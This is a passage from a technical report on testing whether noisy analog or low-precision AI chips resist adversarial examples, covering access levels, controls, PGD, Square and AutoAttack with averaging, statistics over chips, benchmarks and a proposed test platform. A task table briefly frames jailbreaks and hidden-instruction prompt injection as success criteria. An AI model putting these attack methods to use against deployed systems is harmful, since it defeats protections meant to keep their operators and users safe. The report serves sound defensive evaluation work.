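| 6 | The power to disturb the chip | Choose the temperature, voltage or faults as well as the image | Ghavami and colleagues, who simulated bit flips but measured only confidence |

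A higher level of access doesn't always include the lower ones. For example, someone who can query a security camera may never have seen its weights. The tester should still give the attacker the weights at every level, unless the protection works by keeping them secret, as an enclave does. If the tester also carries over all the adversarial examples from lower levels, the measured gain can't increase as access grows. The gain at level 1 is the transferred gain $T$, and the gain at each later level is a value of $D$ for that kind of attacker.

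An ordinary digital chip's outputs are practically the same as the copy's, so an attacker with the weights learns almost nothing new at levels 2 to 5. The tester can therefore measure the chip's robust accuracy once and subtract that figure at all five levels.

### Which level counts?

Designers of hardware defences tend to regard the higher levels as unrealistic. Lammie and colleagues point out that even a query attack on their chip needs the class scores, and that reading these takes considerable knowledge of the hardware. They also doubt that attacks on one noisy chip scale to many. Roy and colleagues expect that differences between chips may make attacks harder to transfer.

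The opposing view comes from Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues apply it to adversarial examples and see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence. By that standard, a level 1 test can show that a countermeasure fails but provides very little evidence that it works. Also, anyone who buys a device has level 3 access to every other copy of the product and, with some skill, could measure the inside of their own.

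Kerckhoffs' principle does allow small secrets, such as an encryption key. Carlini and colleagues set two conditions for them: the defender must be able to replace the secret easily, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract it. A chip's errors meet these conditions to different degrees:

- Noise that changes on every run is an acceptable secret. The attacker may know its distribution but can't know the next draw.
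- The programming errors in an analog chip are replaceable, since rewriting the weights produces new ones. But an attacker with access to the crossbars can extract them, as Lammie and colleagues did with 2,000 random inputs per crossbar.
- The error locations in an undervolted chip come from manufacturing, so the owner can't replace them without replacing the chip.

Carlini and colleagues' example of a bad secret is a fixed random vector that a defender adds to a network's outputs. An attacker can find the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Fixed errors inside a chip have the same weakness, though they are harder to recover because they pass through many layers.

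Whether one attack works on many devices matters for only some products. A spammer needs a trick that works on millions of phones, while a burglar needs to fool only one camera. None of the studies compared earlier tested an attack on a second physical chip, so the claim that attacks don't transfer between chips is still a guess.

The right test level depends on the claim. If a company says its cameras are safe from people who own the same model, it needs a level 3 test. If researchers say a chip's noise makes adversarial examples rarer, they need a level 5 test, because weaker attackers may fail to find examples that exist. Level 6 is necessary only if the designers also claim protection against physical interference, although an attacker could easily warm or cool a device outdoors.

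### What to compare the hardware with

The basic comparison uses the same weights, images and $\varepsilon$ with the countermeasure on and off. The tester can turn off undervolting by raising the voltage back to normal. The tester cannot turn off the noise in an analog chip, so the comparison needs a digital twin, which is a digital version of the network with the same trained weights and rounding at the converters.

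The twin must be trained the same way as the network on the chip. Lammie and colleagues found that hardware-aware training reduced attack success even when the network ran in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. If evaluators compared the chip with the original network, without this training, they would wrongly attribute the improvement to the chip.

A second control should match the chip's accuracy on unaltered images, because many defences can gain robustness by losing accuracy. Lammie and colleagues' digital accelerator with four-bit weights was a good choice of control, but it was about two points more accurate than the chip. The chip was therefore distorting the network more than the control did. A tester could get a closer match by adding random noise to each layer of a digital network and increasing it until accuracy falls to the chip's level. Wang and colleagues similarly tuned the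 strength of each software defence they tested until the defences' accuracies were about equal.

Wang and colleagues also propose a score for comparing defences of different strengths. They divide the increase in the share of attacks that fail by the loss in ordinary accuracy, both in percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the average score was 0.8 for dropout, 6.2 for Gaussian noise, 7.4 for adversarial training and 35.4 for their own random switching. The score becomes unstable when the loss is small. A defence that stops 2 percentage points more attacks and loses 0.1 points of accuracy scores 20, even though it barely helps. They add a small constant to the loss to reduce this problem, but comparing defences at the same ordinary accuracy avoids the division.

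Low precision is also a useful control, but an exact match may be impossible because the number of bits changes in whole steps. Klein notes that some studies found robustness rose and fell irregularly as the number of bits changed. The tester should therefore try several precisions.

If the noisy digital network turns out to be as robust as the chip, the chip's designers could no longer attribute the robustness to analog hardware in particular, and someone with an ordinary processor could get the same benefit. The chip may still be worth using, since it produces its noise without extra computation.

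The tester also needs to test an adversarially trained network on both the chip and the twin. Lammie and colleagues say adversarial training requires too much computation for practical deployment, which may be why they left it out. Most of that computation happens during training, though, and it is manageable for networks as small as theirs. The comparison matters because Tao and colleagues found that a simulated crossbar reduced the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks under small attacks. With transferred Square attacks, they again found losses at small $\varepsilon$ and gains at large $\varepsilon$. Testing at only one value of $\varepsilon$ could show either a loss or a gain, so the tester should report results for a range of values.

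### Running the attacks

An evaluation should use three different kinds of attack. Using both PGD and BIM, for example, adds little to using one of them, because they are nearly the same iterative gradient method.

1. For transferred attacks, the tester builds images on the digital twin and on a simulator, and continues until the copy misclassifies them with high confidence, so that the chip's small errors don't undo the attack.
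2. For gradient attacks, the tester runs PGD through the chip with surrogate gradients and EOT. Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten random starting points work well. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they expect such attacks to need up to 100 or 1,000 steps.
3. For query attacks, the tester uses one method that reads scores, such as Square, and one that reads only labels. These may need more than 100,000 queries per image. On a noisy chip, the tester should average repeated queries.

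Carlini and colleagues write that few realistic attackers could run 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. If a test stops at 100 because the laboratory ran out of time, the result reflects the test's limit rather than the attacker's.

As explained earlier, each image's score comes from the attack that works best on that image. Let $c(a, x_i)$ be 1 if the hardware still classifies image $x_i$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 if it doesn't. For hardware with repeatable outputs, robust accuracy over $N$ images is

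$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{a \in A} c(a, x_i).$$

Reporting accuracy under only the most successful attack gives a higher figure than counting an image as correct only if it survives every attack. For example, PGD might fool a chip on 50 of 100 images and Square on 40, including 20 that survived PGD. Accuracy is 50% under PGD alone, but only 30% against an attacker who tries both.

### Checking that the attack works

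An attack can fail because the defence is good or because the attack is bad. Pintor and colleagues propose six indicators that help to tell which. They designed the indicators for software, and several need adjusting for a noisy chip.

| Indicator | Warning sign | Usual repair | Adjustment for a chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or impossible to compute | Use a surrogate gradient | Expect this on any chip that computes only the forward pass |
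| Unstable predictions | Tiny changes to the input alter the loss by at least 10% on average | Use EOT | Rerun the unchanged input to see how much of the variation is noise |
| Silent success | The attack found a working image but returned a later one that fails | Return the best image found | Confirm the best image on fresh runs, since it may only have been lucky |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps brought at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Take more or larger steps | Average the loss over several runs, since lucky readings look like progress |
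| Transfer failure | The image fools the surrogate but not the target | Improve the surrogate | Compare the simulator with the chip layer by layer |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Use a different loss | None |

Pintor and colleagues check the first two indicators on ten inputs before running the full attack, because a bad gradient would waste the rest of the computation. They check the others afterwards and repeat the attack on the affected images. Repairing the attacks lowered accuracy from 32% to 0% for a defence that randomly transforms its inputs, from 77% to 1% for a detector of adversarial examples, and from 67% to 9% for k-WTA. For k-WTA, two indicators were still active on some images, so a longer attack might have lowered accuracy further.

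Silent success, in which an attack finds an adversarial example and then loses it, affected the PGD code in four popular software libraries. One was the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which Lammie and colleagues later used with mostly default settings. Their version may have included a fix, but if it didn't, they would have missed any adversarial example that PGD lost this way.

Carlini and colleagues also recommend some simpler checks. An attack with many steps should work better than one with a single step, and a larger $\varepsilon$ should always help the attacker. Doubling the number of steps should not change the result. If it does, the attack hadn't finished. With a large enough $\varepsilon$, accuracy should fall to the level of random guessing, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. The approximate multiplier that kept 85% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ would have failed this check. Lammie and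 colleagues stopped increasing $\varepsilon$ when the images themselves began to look like another class, which is sensible for measuring robustness but leaves out this check.

For defenses that use randomness, Carlini and colleagues also suggest fixing the noise to a single draw and confirming that the attack then succeeds. This is impossible on a physical chip, but a tester can do it in a simulator and then gradually restore the noise.

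*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) recommends testing a deterministic version of every random defence. In its tests, deterministic versions of three software defences kept most of their robustness. One of them, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model. Its robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise each time, 83% when it alternated between two fixed noise patterns, and 67% with only one.

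The same comparison would help explain a chip's robustness. If a simulated chip is just as robust with its noise frozen, the errors have probably moved the decision boundary. If freezing the noise makes the chip much easier to fool, either the randomness really helps or the EOT attack used too few runs. The tester should increase the number of runs before concluding that the randomness helps.

Evaluators can search more directly when the hardware gives repeatable results, as approximate multipliers do. Lucas and colleagues pick a few random directions in which to change an image and test every point on a grid. Three directions with 21 positions each give 9,261 points. The search needs no gradients, so it can reveal gradient masking. On a network with k-WTA, the grid search succeeded on 95% of the images for which at least one method could fool the network, while PGD with one starting point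 succeeded on 63%. On an undefended network, the figures were much closer, at 98% and 92%.

### Repeating runs on noisy hardware

A noisy chip can misclassify an image by chance, so an attack that checks the label at every step has many opportunities to count a random error as a success. If each of 50 steps has an independent 2% chance of such an error, the chance of at least one is 64%.

In *Stochastic Security*, Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020) dealt with this by using more runs of their defence to confirm an attack than to build it. The defence, which is software, repeatedly adjusts a noisy image to make it look more natural, then classifies it, and averages many such runs to reach a decision. At each step of PGD, they averaged 15 runs to get the gradient and the label. If the label was wrong, they made 150 new runs and counted the attack as successful only if the average was still wrong.

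The two numbers of runs differ because they serve different purposes. The attack was close to full strength with 15 to 20 runs per step, but when Hill and colleagues averaged only about ten runs to classify images, some that the defence classified correctly on average got wrong labels. Using 150 runs at every step would have avoided this but taken ten times the computation, and testing all 10,000 images already took two and a half days on four graphics cards. The adapted attack was worth the effort because it reduced the defence's accuracy to 54.90% at 8/255, compared with 78.91% under PGD built on the classifier alone.

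This scoring method is right for a device that averages 150 runs before it answers. Most chips will run each image only once to save energy, so chance errors will reach the user. For such a chip, the tester should estimate $p_i$, the probability that a single run classifies image $i$ correctly after the strongest attack. The robust accuracy for one attempt is the average of the $p_i$. The tester must choose the strongest attack on one set of runs and measure $p_i$ on another, or the choice will favour attacks that succeeded by chance.

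If the attacker can submit the same image $k$ times and needs only one error, the robust accuracy is

$$R_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^{\,k}.$$

An image that fools a randomised chip 20% of the time has an 89% chance ($1 - 0.8^{10}$) of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. Lucas and colleagues call this the nag factor, after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. They found that randomised smoothing was less robust against a persistent attacker than a version that always uses the same noise, even when each answer was a vote over 100 noisy copies of the image.

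The result holds on average over many images, not for each one. A deterministic network may misclassify a particular image every time, while a noisy one sometimes gets it right. Runs on a chip may not be independent, because some of the noise in phase-change memory fluctuates slowly. Ten runs within a millisecond might all have nearly the same error, so the tester should also spread runs over time.

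Unaltered images need the same number of tries. Otherwise the tester will blame the attack for errors that the chip makes anyway.

### How many images and chips?

For hardware with repeatable outputs, the 95% margin of error on a robust accuracy $R$ is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{N}}.$$

A test on 100 images has a margin of error of about ±10 points, which is small enough to detect a drop from 67% to 9% but too large to detect a gain of five points.

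Testing the chip and its twin on the same images makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, the chip resists the attack on 120 that fool the twin, and the twin resists it on 70 that fool the chip. The gain is five percentage points, with a margin of error of about ±2.7. With a separate set of 1,000 images for each, the margin would be about ±4.4.

More images can't show how much chips differ from one another. If a tester tries 10,000 images on one chip, the result is precise for that chip but has no margin of error for the product. The chip is therefore the unit of sampling. With $C$ chips, an average gain of $\bar{D}$ and a standard deviation of $s$ between chips, the 95% interval is

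$$\bar{D} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{C}},$$

where $t$ is a factor that is larger for small samples. If $s$ is two points, the margin is ±5.0 points with three chips, ±2.5 with five and ±1.4 with ten. The chips should come from more than one production batch, since neighbours on the same wafer may be unusually similar.

Each chip also needs testing at different temperatures and ages. Analog noise changes with temperature, and Klein describes a training method, VANT, that prepares networks for this. Age matters because conductances drift. Drift can distort results even within a single session, so Lammie and colleagues alternated altered images with their originals. Any fall in accuracy over time then affected both about equally.

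### A test plan for an analog accelerator

A hypothetical accelerator classifies CIFAR-10 images and takes one millisecond per inference. Its designers claim that its errors make adversarial examples rarer, so the test needs level 5 access. The designers can read the input to every layer and the final scores.

1. Before any attack, the testers publish the claim, the values of $\varepsilon$, the attacks and the rule for deciding what counts as a gain.
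2. They train one ordinary network and one adversarially trained network, both with hardware-aware training. They load each network onto five chips from at least two production batches.
3. They give each chip its own 1,000 test images, 100 from each class, and run the same images on the digital twin. Since no two chips share images, the spread of the five results reflects differences between images as well as between chips.
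4. They tune a digital network with random noise until its ordinary accuracy is within half a point of the chips' average, using images that are not in the test. A four-bit network serves as another control.
5. They estimate the weights on each chip with 2,000 random inputs per crossbar, and repeat this every hour to follow the drift.
6. They attack the ordinary network at $\varepsilon = 2/255$, because it would have almost no robust accuracy at larger limits, and the adversarially trained one at 8/255. PGD takes 100 steps from each of ten random starting points and averages ten runs per step. Square makes 1,000 queries and averages ten runs for each.
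7. These attacks produce eleven altered versions of each image, and transfers from the twin and the simulator bring the total to 13. The testers run each version 15 times and choose the one that fools the chip most often. They then make 150 new runs of that version and 150 of the original, alternating between them. The 150 runs also form 15 groups of ten, and the share of groups without an error estimates accuracy against ten tries.
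8. They apply the six indicators and the simpler checks. On 100 images per chip, they repeat both attacks with twice as many steps or queries. On 200, they run PGD from one starting point at four other values of $\varepsilon$, including 0.2 and 0.5.
9. They repeat steps 5 to 7 on 200 images per chip in the cold, in the heat, and a month after programming the weights.

For level 3, the testers can use the chips they already have. For each chip, they build images by averaging gradients over the other four, then measure how often those images fool it. This also tests the claim that attacks don't transfer between chips.

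| Part of the test | Calculation for five chips and two networks | Inferences |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100 steps × 10 runs × 10 starts × 1,000 images × 10 | 100 million |
| Square | 1,000 queries × 10 runs × 1,000 images × 10 | 100 million |
| Choosing the strongest version | 13 versions × 15 runs × 1,000 images × 10 | 2 million |
| Confirming it | 2 × 150 runs × 1,000 images × 10 | 3 million |
| Attacks built on the other four chips | 100 steps × 10 runs × 4 chips × 200 images × 10 | 8 million |
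| Twice the steps and queries | 40,000 runs × 100 images × 10 | 40 million |
| Four other values of $\varepsilon$ | 4 × 100 steps × 10 runs × 200 images × 10 | 8 million |
| Cold, heat and age | 3 × about 20,500 runs × 200 images × 10 | 123 million |
| Total | | 384 million |

At one millisecond each, the inferences take about 107 hours, or 21 hours if the five chips run in parallel. The month of ageing takes much longer. A simulator that needs one second per inference would take 12 years, so a tester without chips would have to use fewer images. The controls add little time if a graphics card can process 10,000 of these small images per second, because the noisy digital network would then need under six hours for the main attacks.

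The rule for a gain applies to the adversarially trained network at 8/255. For each chip, the testers subtract the twin's robust accuracy from the chip's to get $D$. They accept the designers' claim only if all of the following hold:

- The attack passes its checks. Doubling its length lowers robust accuracy by no more than one point, and accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ is about 10%.
- The whole 95% interval for the average $D$ lies above zero, and so does the interval when the noisy digital network replaces the twin.
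- The average $D$ stays above zero in the cold, in the heat and after a month.

The testers use accuracy for a single attempt, or for ten attempts if the product lets people retry freely. If only the ordinary network passes, the designers can claim a benefit for undefended networks but not for adversarially trained ones.

Suppose the five chips gain 6, 4, 7, 3 and 5 points over the twin. The average is 5 and the interval runs from about 3 to 7, so this part of the rule is met. If they instead gain 9, 1, 6, −2 and 6 points, the average is 4, but the interval runs from about −1.5 to 9.5, so the result is inconclusive. More images per chip would barely help, because most of the spread comes from differences between chips. The testers would need about 22 chips to reduce the margin to two points.

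## Which benchmarks, attack suites and test platforms are needed?

Testers need attack software that works on noisy chips, simulators that match real devices, and access to the devices themselves. Good software already exists for attacking digital models and for simulating analog chips. Combining the two is harder, because attack suites are usually designed for exact gradients and repeatable outputs, and the analog benchmark described below includes no adversarial attacks.

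### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into a suite called AutoAttack, which needs no tuning by the user:

1. APGD, the version of PGD that sets its own step size, runs for 100 steps with the usual loss (cross-entropy).
2. APGD runs again with a different loss, for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
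3. FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, also for 100 steps towards each of nine classes.
4. Square makes 5,000 queries.

APGD starts with a step size of $2\varepsilon$. At set points in the run, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it continues from the best image so far.

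The second loss is useful for hardware that distorts the size of the class scores. Let $z_y$ be the correct class's score, and let $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ be the highest and third-highest scores. The basic form of this loss, called the difference of logits ratio (DLR), is

$$\text{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

Multiplying every class score by five leaves the DLR loss unchanged, but it can make the cross-entropy loss so flat that its gradient vanishes. One CIFAR-10 network kept 79.67% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy and only 41.16% with DLR. DLR would therefore be a good test of Guesmi and colleagues' approximate multiplier, which may have flattened the cross-entropy loss in the same way.

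Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten points. No single attack would have done as well. APGD with DLR was within 12 points of the best attack on every model, but each of the other attacks was at least 59 points behind on some model. AutoAttack is still a standard test, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) used it on 1,024 images.

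Testing an image that survives all four attacks takes at least 6,900 runs of the model, or about seven seconds on a chip that needs one millisecond per run. On a fast chip, noise and missing gradients are therefore bigger obstacles than running time.

#### AutoAttack on noisy models

For randomised defences, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step of APGD. For Square, they kept a patch only if it helped on average over 20 runs, and they cut the attack to 1,000 iterations to save time. They dropped FAB because it returns images at or very near the decision boundary, where a little noise can undo the attack.

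This version gave lower accuracy than the designers had reported in all nine tests. One defence's accuracy fell from 52.8% to 26.3%. But six of the tests used variants of a single defence with so little randomness that Croce and Hein attacked it without averaging over repeated runs. So only three tests provide evidence that 20 runs are enough, and a very noisy chip might need hundreds.

The Square attack did badly on noisy models, even with averaging. On one randomised ensemble with 82.39% ordinary accuracy, Square reduced accuracy only to 78.61%, while APGD reduced it to 48.81%. A tester who could only query a similarly noisy chip might think it almost immune to attack.

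Another weakness is that AutoAttack decides from a single run whether an image is adversarial, so a chance error can end the search too early. In *AutoAttackFix*, Liu, Liu and colleagues identify this problem and modify how the attack selects images.

Testers also have to supply gradients for chips that don't compute them. The surrogate gradients described earlier often work well, but a poor approximation can make a defence look more robust than it is. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found this problem in BaRT, a defence whose designers had tested it with approximate gradients for its image transformations. Exact gradients gave a stronger attack. A hardware attack suite should therefore include a small simulated chip with known derivatives, so that testers can compare their surrogate gradients with exact ones.

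### RobustBench

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses AutoAttack to rank image classifiers publicly. For CIFAR-10, it limits perturbations to 8/255 in $L_\infty$ or 0.5 in $L_2$. Its three rules for accepting models exclude most of the hardware discussed so far.

| Rule | Reason for the rule | Hardware it would exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients are generally not zero | Gradient attacks fail, query attacks are weaker, and surrogate gradients are hard to standardise | Chips that round heavily or compute only the forward pass |
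| The output is the same on every run | EOT may not be enough, and robust accuracy itself needs a new definition | Noisy analog chips, undervolted chips with random errors, random precision switching |
| The model runs no optimisation while classifying | Gradients become very expensive | None of the countermeasures above |

These rules are sensible for a ranking that runs automatically. Croce and colleagues preferred reliable results to including every defence, and they promise to relax the rules if a reliable standard test becomes available. According to the project's page on PyPI, a public index of Python software, defences that break these rules often only hinder gradient attacks, except for those with provable guarantees.

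AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of even a model that follows the rules. It left the k-WTA defence with 18.50% accuracy, but running Square from 30 starting points instead of one reduced this to 7.40%. Croce and colleagues therefore made AutoAttack print a warning whenever Square lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level the gradient attacks reached. On a noisy chip the warning might never appear, because the noise weakens Square too.

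RobustBench also requires entrants to share their trained models, though not necessarily publicly. It marks entries without a model as unverified and may remove them. A hardware ranking would need another way to check results, because entrants can't submit a chip as a file.

### AttackBench and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

A correct attack algorithm can still fail because of the software that runs it. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) describe AttackBench, a benchmark that ranks attacks instead of defences. They ran 102 attacks, including versions of the same algorithm from different software libraries, on nine networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Every attack had the same budget of forward and backward passes. AttackBench saves the best adversarial image found within that budget, even if the attack would have returned a worse one.

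For each network, AttackBench plots robust accuracy against $\varepsilon$ for every attack. It then draws a curve through the lowest accuracy that any attack reached at each $\varepsilon$. An attack's optimality score depends on the area between its curve and this lowest curve, and a score of 100% means the curves are identical. The best attacks overall were σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD.

The same attack could score very differently in different libraries. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in the AdvLib library and 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). Cinà and colleagues say such gaps often come from small details, such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Some attacks in the libraries also crashed.

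Lammie and colleagues used ART to attack IBM's analog chip. They used ART's PGD, not APGD, so the 26% score doesn't apply to their results, but it is a reason for testers to check their attack software before trusting a result from a new chip. A simple check is to attack a well-studied digital network first. AutoAttack leaves Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with 44.04% accuracy at 8/255, so if a laboratory's software leaves it with 60%, the software or its settings are at fault.

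AttackBench can't yet rank attacks for hardware. The original paper, *AttackBench* (2024), covers only gradient-based attacks on image classifiers and leaves gradient-free ones to future work. For hardware, its budget should also count forward and backward passes separately, because a forward pass on a chip uses scarce chip time, while a backward pass through a digital copy may take almost no resources.

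### Analog simulators

IBM's AIHWKit and Sandia National Laboratories' CrossSim simulate neural networks running on analog hardware. *AnalogNAS-Bench* (Bessalah, Abdelmoumen and colleagues, 2025) used AIHWKit to compare many small network designs up to 30 days after programming. Median accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.41% on digital hardware and 60.70% on simulated analog hardware. Hardware-aware training raised the analog median to 85.49%.

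In AnalogNAS-Bench, "robust" means accurate despite noise and drift, and the benchmark includes no adversarial images. It is still useful for planning attacks because it shows how much a result can depend on the network. Two designs with the same operations in a different order had accuracies of 86.02% and 44.27% on the simulated hardware. A test of one ResNet may therefore be a poor guide to other networks on the same chip.

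The benchmark also compared how designs ranked on different hardware, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation between accuracy at low precision and accuracy under analog noise was only 0.34, so low precision is a useful control but a poor substitute for analog noise.

Adding an attacker to AnalogNAS-Bench should be fairly easy, since everything already runs in software. Running PGD on a few hundred of its networks would show whether designs that tolerate noise also resist adversarial images. However, the benchmark's results are complete only for CIFAR-10.

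*Incorruptible Neural Networks* (Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues, 2026) used CrossSim to simulate two types of memory, RRAM and SONOS. The typical weight error was about ten times larger in RRAM than in SONOS. A network without special training classified 65.61% of CIFAR-100 images correctly on simulated RRAM and 79.31% on simulated SONOS. A claim that "analog hardware" improves robustness is therefore too vague to test unless it specifies the device.

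Jacobson and colleagues repeated each test with ten draws of the noise and three separately trained networks. On RRAM, accuracy varied by 2.68 points (one standard deviation) between noise draws and 0.51 points between trained networks. An attack benchmark should also report these two sources of variation separately. The study covered only random errors in the weights, so its results don't measure adversarial robustness.

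### An open target from cryptography

Researchers who study encryption chips have faced a similar problem, because companies rarely let outsiders examine protected products. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI helped by publishing a version of AES, a standard encryption method, that runs on a common microcontroller and is protected by both masking and shuffling. ANSSI's first leakage test found no sign of secret data in up to 100,000 measurements.

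Bronchain and Standaert (2020), in *Side-Channel Countermeasures’ Dissection and the Limits of Closed Source Security Evaluations*, recovered the full key with fewer than 2,000. They read the code and took the protections apart one at a time. The chip hides each secret byte $x$ as

$$C = (r_m \otimes x) \oplus r_a,$$

where $r_m$ and $r_a$ are random bytes, $\otimes$ is a special multiplication for bytes, and $\oplus$ compares two bytes bit by bit. Before each encryption, the chip builds a table from $r_m$. This leaks so much that Bronchain and Standaert could identify $r_m$ from a single measurement every time.

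One of the shuffled steps had only four possible orders, and the researchers identified the right one 98% of the time. That left only ordinary two-share masking, which gives little protection on a chip with so little noise. Their best attack needed about 2,000 measurements, or 900 if the attacker could then try the four billion most likely keys.

The attack also needed 500,000 preparatory measurements, which Bronchain and Standaert made with known keys and random values to learn how the chip leaks. They used a slightly different chip from ANSSI's, but when ANSSI shared its own measurements, they recovered the key from about 5,000 of them, so the change of chip doesn't explain why the first test found nothing.

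Bronchain and Standaert then tried a neural network that had the same parts of the measurements but no information about the random values, and it failed. In simulations, a similar network couldn't learn the byte multiplication, a step that is trivial for anyone who has read the code, even with a hundred times as many measurements. The experiments show how an evaluator without the design could badly overestimate a product's security, though Bronchain and Standaert acknowledge that they don't prove a better automated attack would fail.

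According to Bronchain and Standaert, certification schemes can discourage openness. The schemes rate an attack as more difficult if it needs sensitive design information, so a company that publishes its design may get a lower rating. A scheme for AI hardware should avoid this by assuming that the attacker knows the design, as Kerckhoffs' principle requires.

ANSSI built its target for research, so it didn't have to reveal a commercial product. A chip maker or public agency could do something similar with one small image classifier, publishing the weights, the code that loads them onto the chip, and measurements from every layer. An open design would help much less without access to the hardware, though, and few people can buy an analog AI chip, whereas anyone can buy the microcontroller ANSSI used.

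### What should a shared platform include?

A platform needs a common interface so that researchers can write an attack once and run it on many chips. It could be quite small:

```
chip.run(images, repeats=10)        # class scores from ten separate runs
chip.run(images, output="label")    # for attackers who see only the label
chip.read_layers(images)            # the inputs and outputs of every layer
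chip.status()                       # device, temperature, age and runs used
```

The same commands should work on a simulator. An evaluator could disable `read_layers` to test an attacker with less access. The platform should count every run, including repeats, because attack software might count ten averaged runs as one query.

Each simulator needs a released model of the device and the measurements behind it. Testers should compare the simulator with the chip on adversarial images as well as ordinary ones, since an attack may produce unusual values inside the network. They should build the adversarial images on the simulator and run them on the chip. If the images succeed 80% of the time on the simulator but only 50% on the chip, the simulator is missing some errors that matter to an attacker. The simulator should also let testers freeze the noise for the deterministic tests that Lucas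 and colleagues recommend.

The platform should offer each network design in four versions, using ordinary or adversarial training, each with and without hardware-aware training. Three training runs of each version would make 12 networks per design. RobustBench's public collection has many adversarially trained networks, but its top-ranked ones are far too large for IBM's chip, which holds 4.2 million weights.

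#### Attacks that need hardware

Ordinary attack suites have no reason to include drift, differences between chips, or faults. A hardware suite needs a module for each.

To test drift, the tester builds adversarial images just after programming the chip and runs them again after a minute, an hour, a day and a month, the intervals that AnalogNAS-Bench already uses. A stronger attack averages gradients over simulated chips of different ages. To test transfer between chips, the tester builds images on each chip and runs them on all the others. Five chips give 20 pairs, and the platform should publish the result for each pair because the average could hide a few chips that are easy to fool.

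Faults and altered images need a joint limit. Suppose an attacker can flip at most $b$ bits in the stored weights and change each image by at most $\varepsilon$. Let $\theta_F$ be the weights after the attacker flips a set of bits $F$, and let $c$ be 1 if the model is correct and 0 if it isn't. The robust accuracy is then

$$R(b,\varepsilon) = \min_{|F|\leq b}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\leq\varepsilon} c(\theta_F,\, x_i+\delta_i).$$

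The attacker chooses one set of flips for the whole device but a new change $\delta_i$ for each image. Setting $b=0$ gives ordinary robust accuracy, and setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives accuracy under faults alone.

There are too many combinations of bit flips to test them all. Even the small digit classifier that Ghavami and colleagues attacked has 493,648 bits, which gives about 122 billion possible pairs of flips. The module would have to use gradients to choose promising bits, and it should include random flips as a baseline.

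#### Tasks beyond small images

Most of the tests so far used CIFAR-10, where an answer is simply right or wrong. Other tasks need their own measures of success.

| Task | What the attacker changes | When the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in images | Pixels, within $\varepsilon$ | The model misses an object, mislabels it or reports one that isn't there |
| Classifying text | A few words | The answer becomes wrong, and human readers agree that the meaning hasn't changed |
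| Refusing harmful requests | Text added to the request | The model gives the harmful help |
| Following the user and not a hidden instruction | Text in a document that the model reads | The model does what the hidden instruction asks |

Researchers usually score object detectors by mean average precision, which combines how many objects the model finds with how often its detections are right. Kang and Baek's results are a good reason to also count the three kinds of error separately. For a car, the share of pedestrians the detector still finds may matter more than any average.

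For text classification, the human check would have helped with the RoBERTa simulation, where some of the altered sentences were garbled.

Chatbots are harder to test on noisy hardware. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token affects the next. If noise changes 1% of tokens, and the changes are independent, 87% of 200-token answers will differ from the noise-free version. Most of these differences will be harmless, so testers have to judge what each answer says.

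Testers should first make the model always choose its most likely token, so that the hardware is the only source of randomness, and then repeat the test with the product's normal settings. Users can usually ask a chatbot again, so a request should count as resisted only if, say, ten attempts all fail. Testers also need to measure how well the model answers ordinary questions, because a chip noisy enough to make it produce nonsense would prevent harmful answers but also make the model useless.

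Large language models don't fit on the analog chip in the tests above, so analog tests would have to start with simulations or very small models. Low-precision digital chips already run language models, so researchers could start testing those chips now.

### Access to the chips

A vendor could give outsiders access to its chips in three main ways, which differ in cost and in how much the vendor has to reveal.

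| Access | Main cost | What the vendor reveals | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chips | Running a few shared chips and the software around them | Outputs, and layer values if the test needs them | Testers can't measure emissions or check which chip they are using |
| Loaned boards | A board and technical support for each research group | Drivers, calibration tools and a chip that borrowers could take apart | Each group has only a few chips |
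| Independent laboratory | Weeks or months of specialist work on each product | Potentially the whole design, in confidence | Outsiders can't check the work unless the laboratory publishes it |

Remote access is probably the best place to start, because many groups can share the cost of one installation. The system has to handle images in large batches. The test plan in the previous section needs 384 million inferences, and sending each as a separate request with a 50-millisecond delay would add 222 days. Sending 1,000 images per request would reduce this to about five hours. Alternatively, the vendor could let testers run their attack code on a computer next to the chip.

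Loaned boards are better for testing temperature, ageing and side channels. They also make it harder for a vendor to supply an unusually good chip or change its settings during a test, particularly if the borrowers choose boards at random from a production batch.

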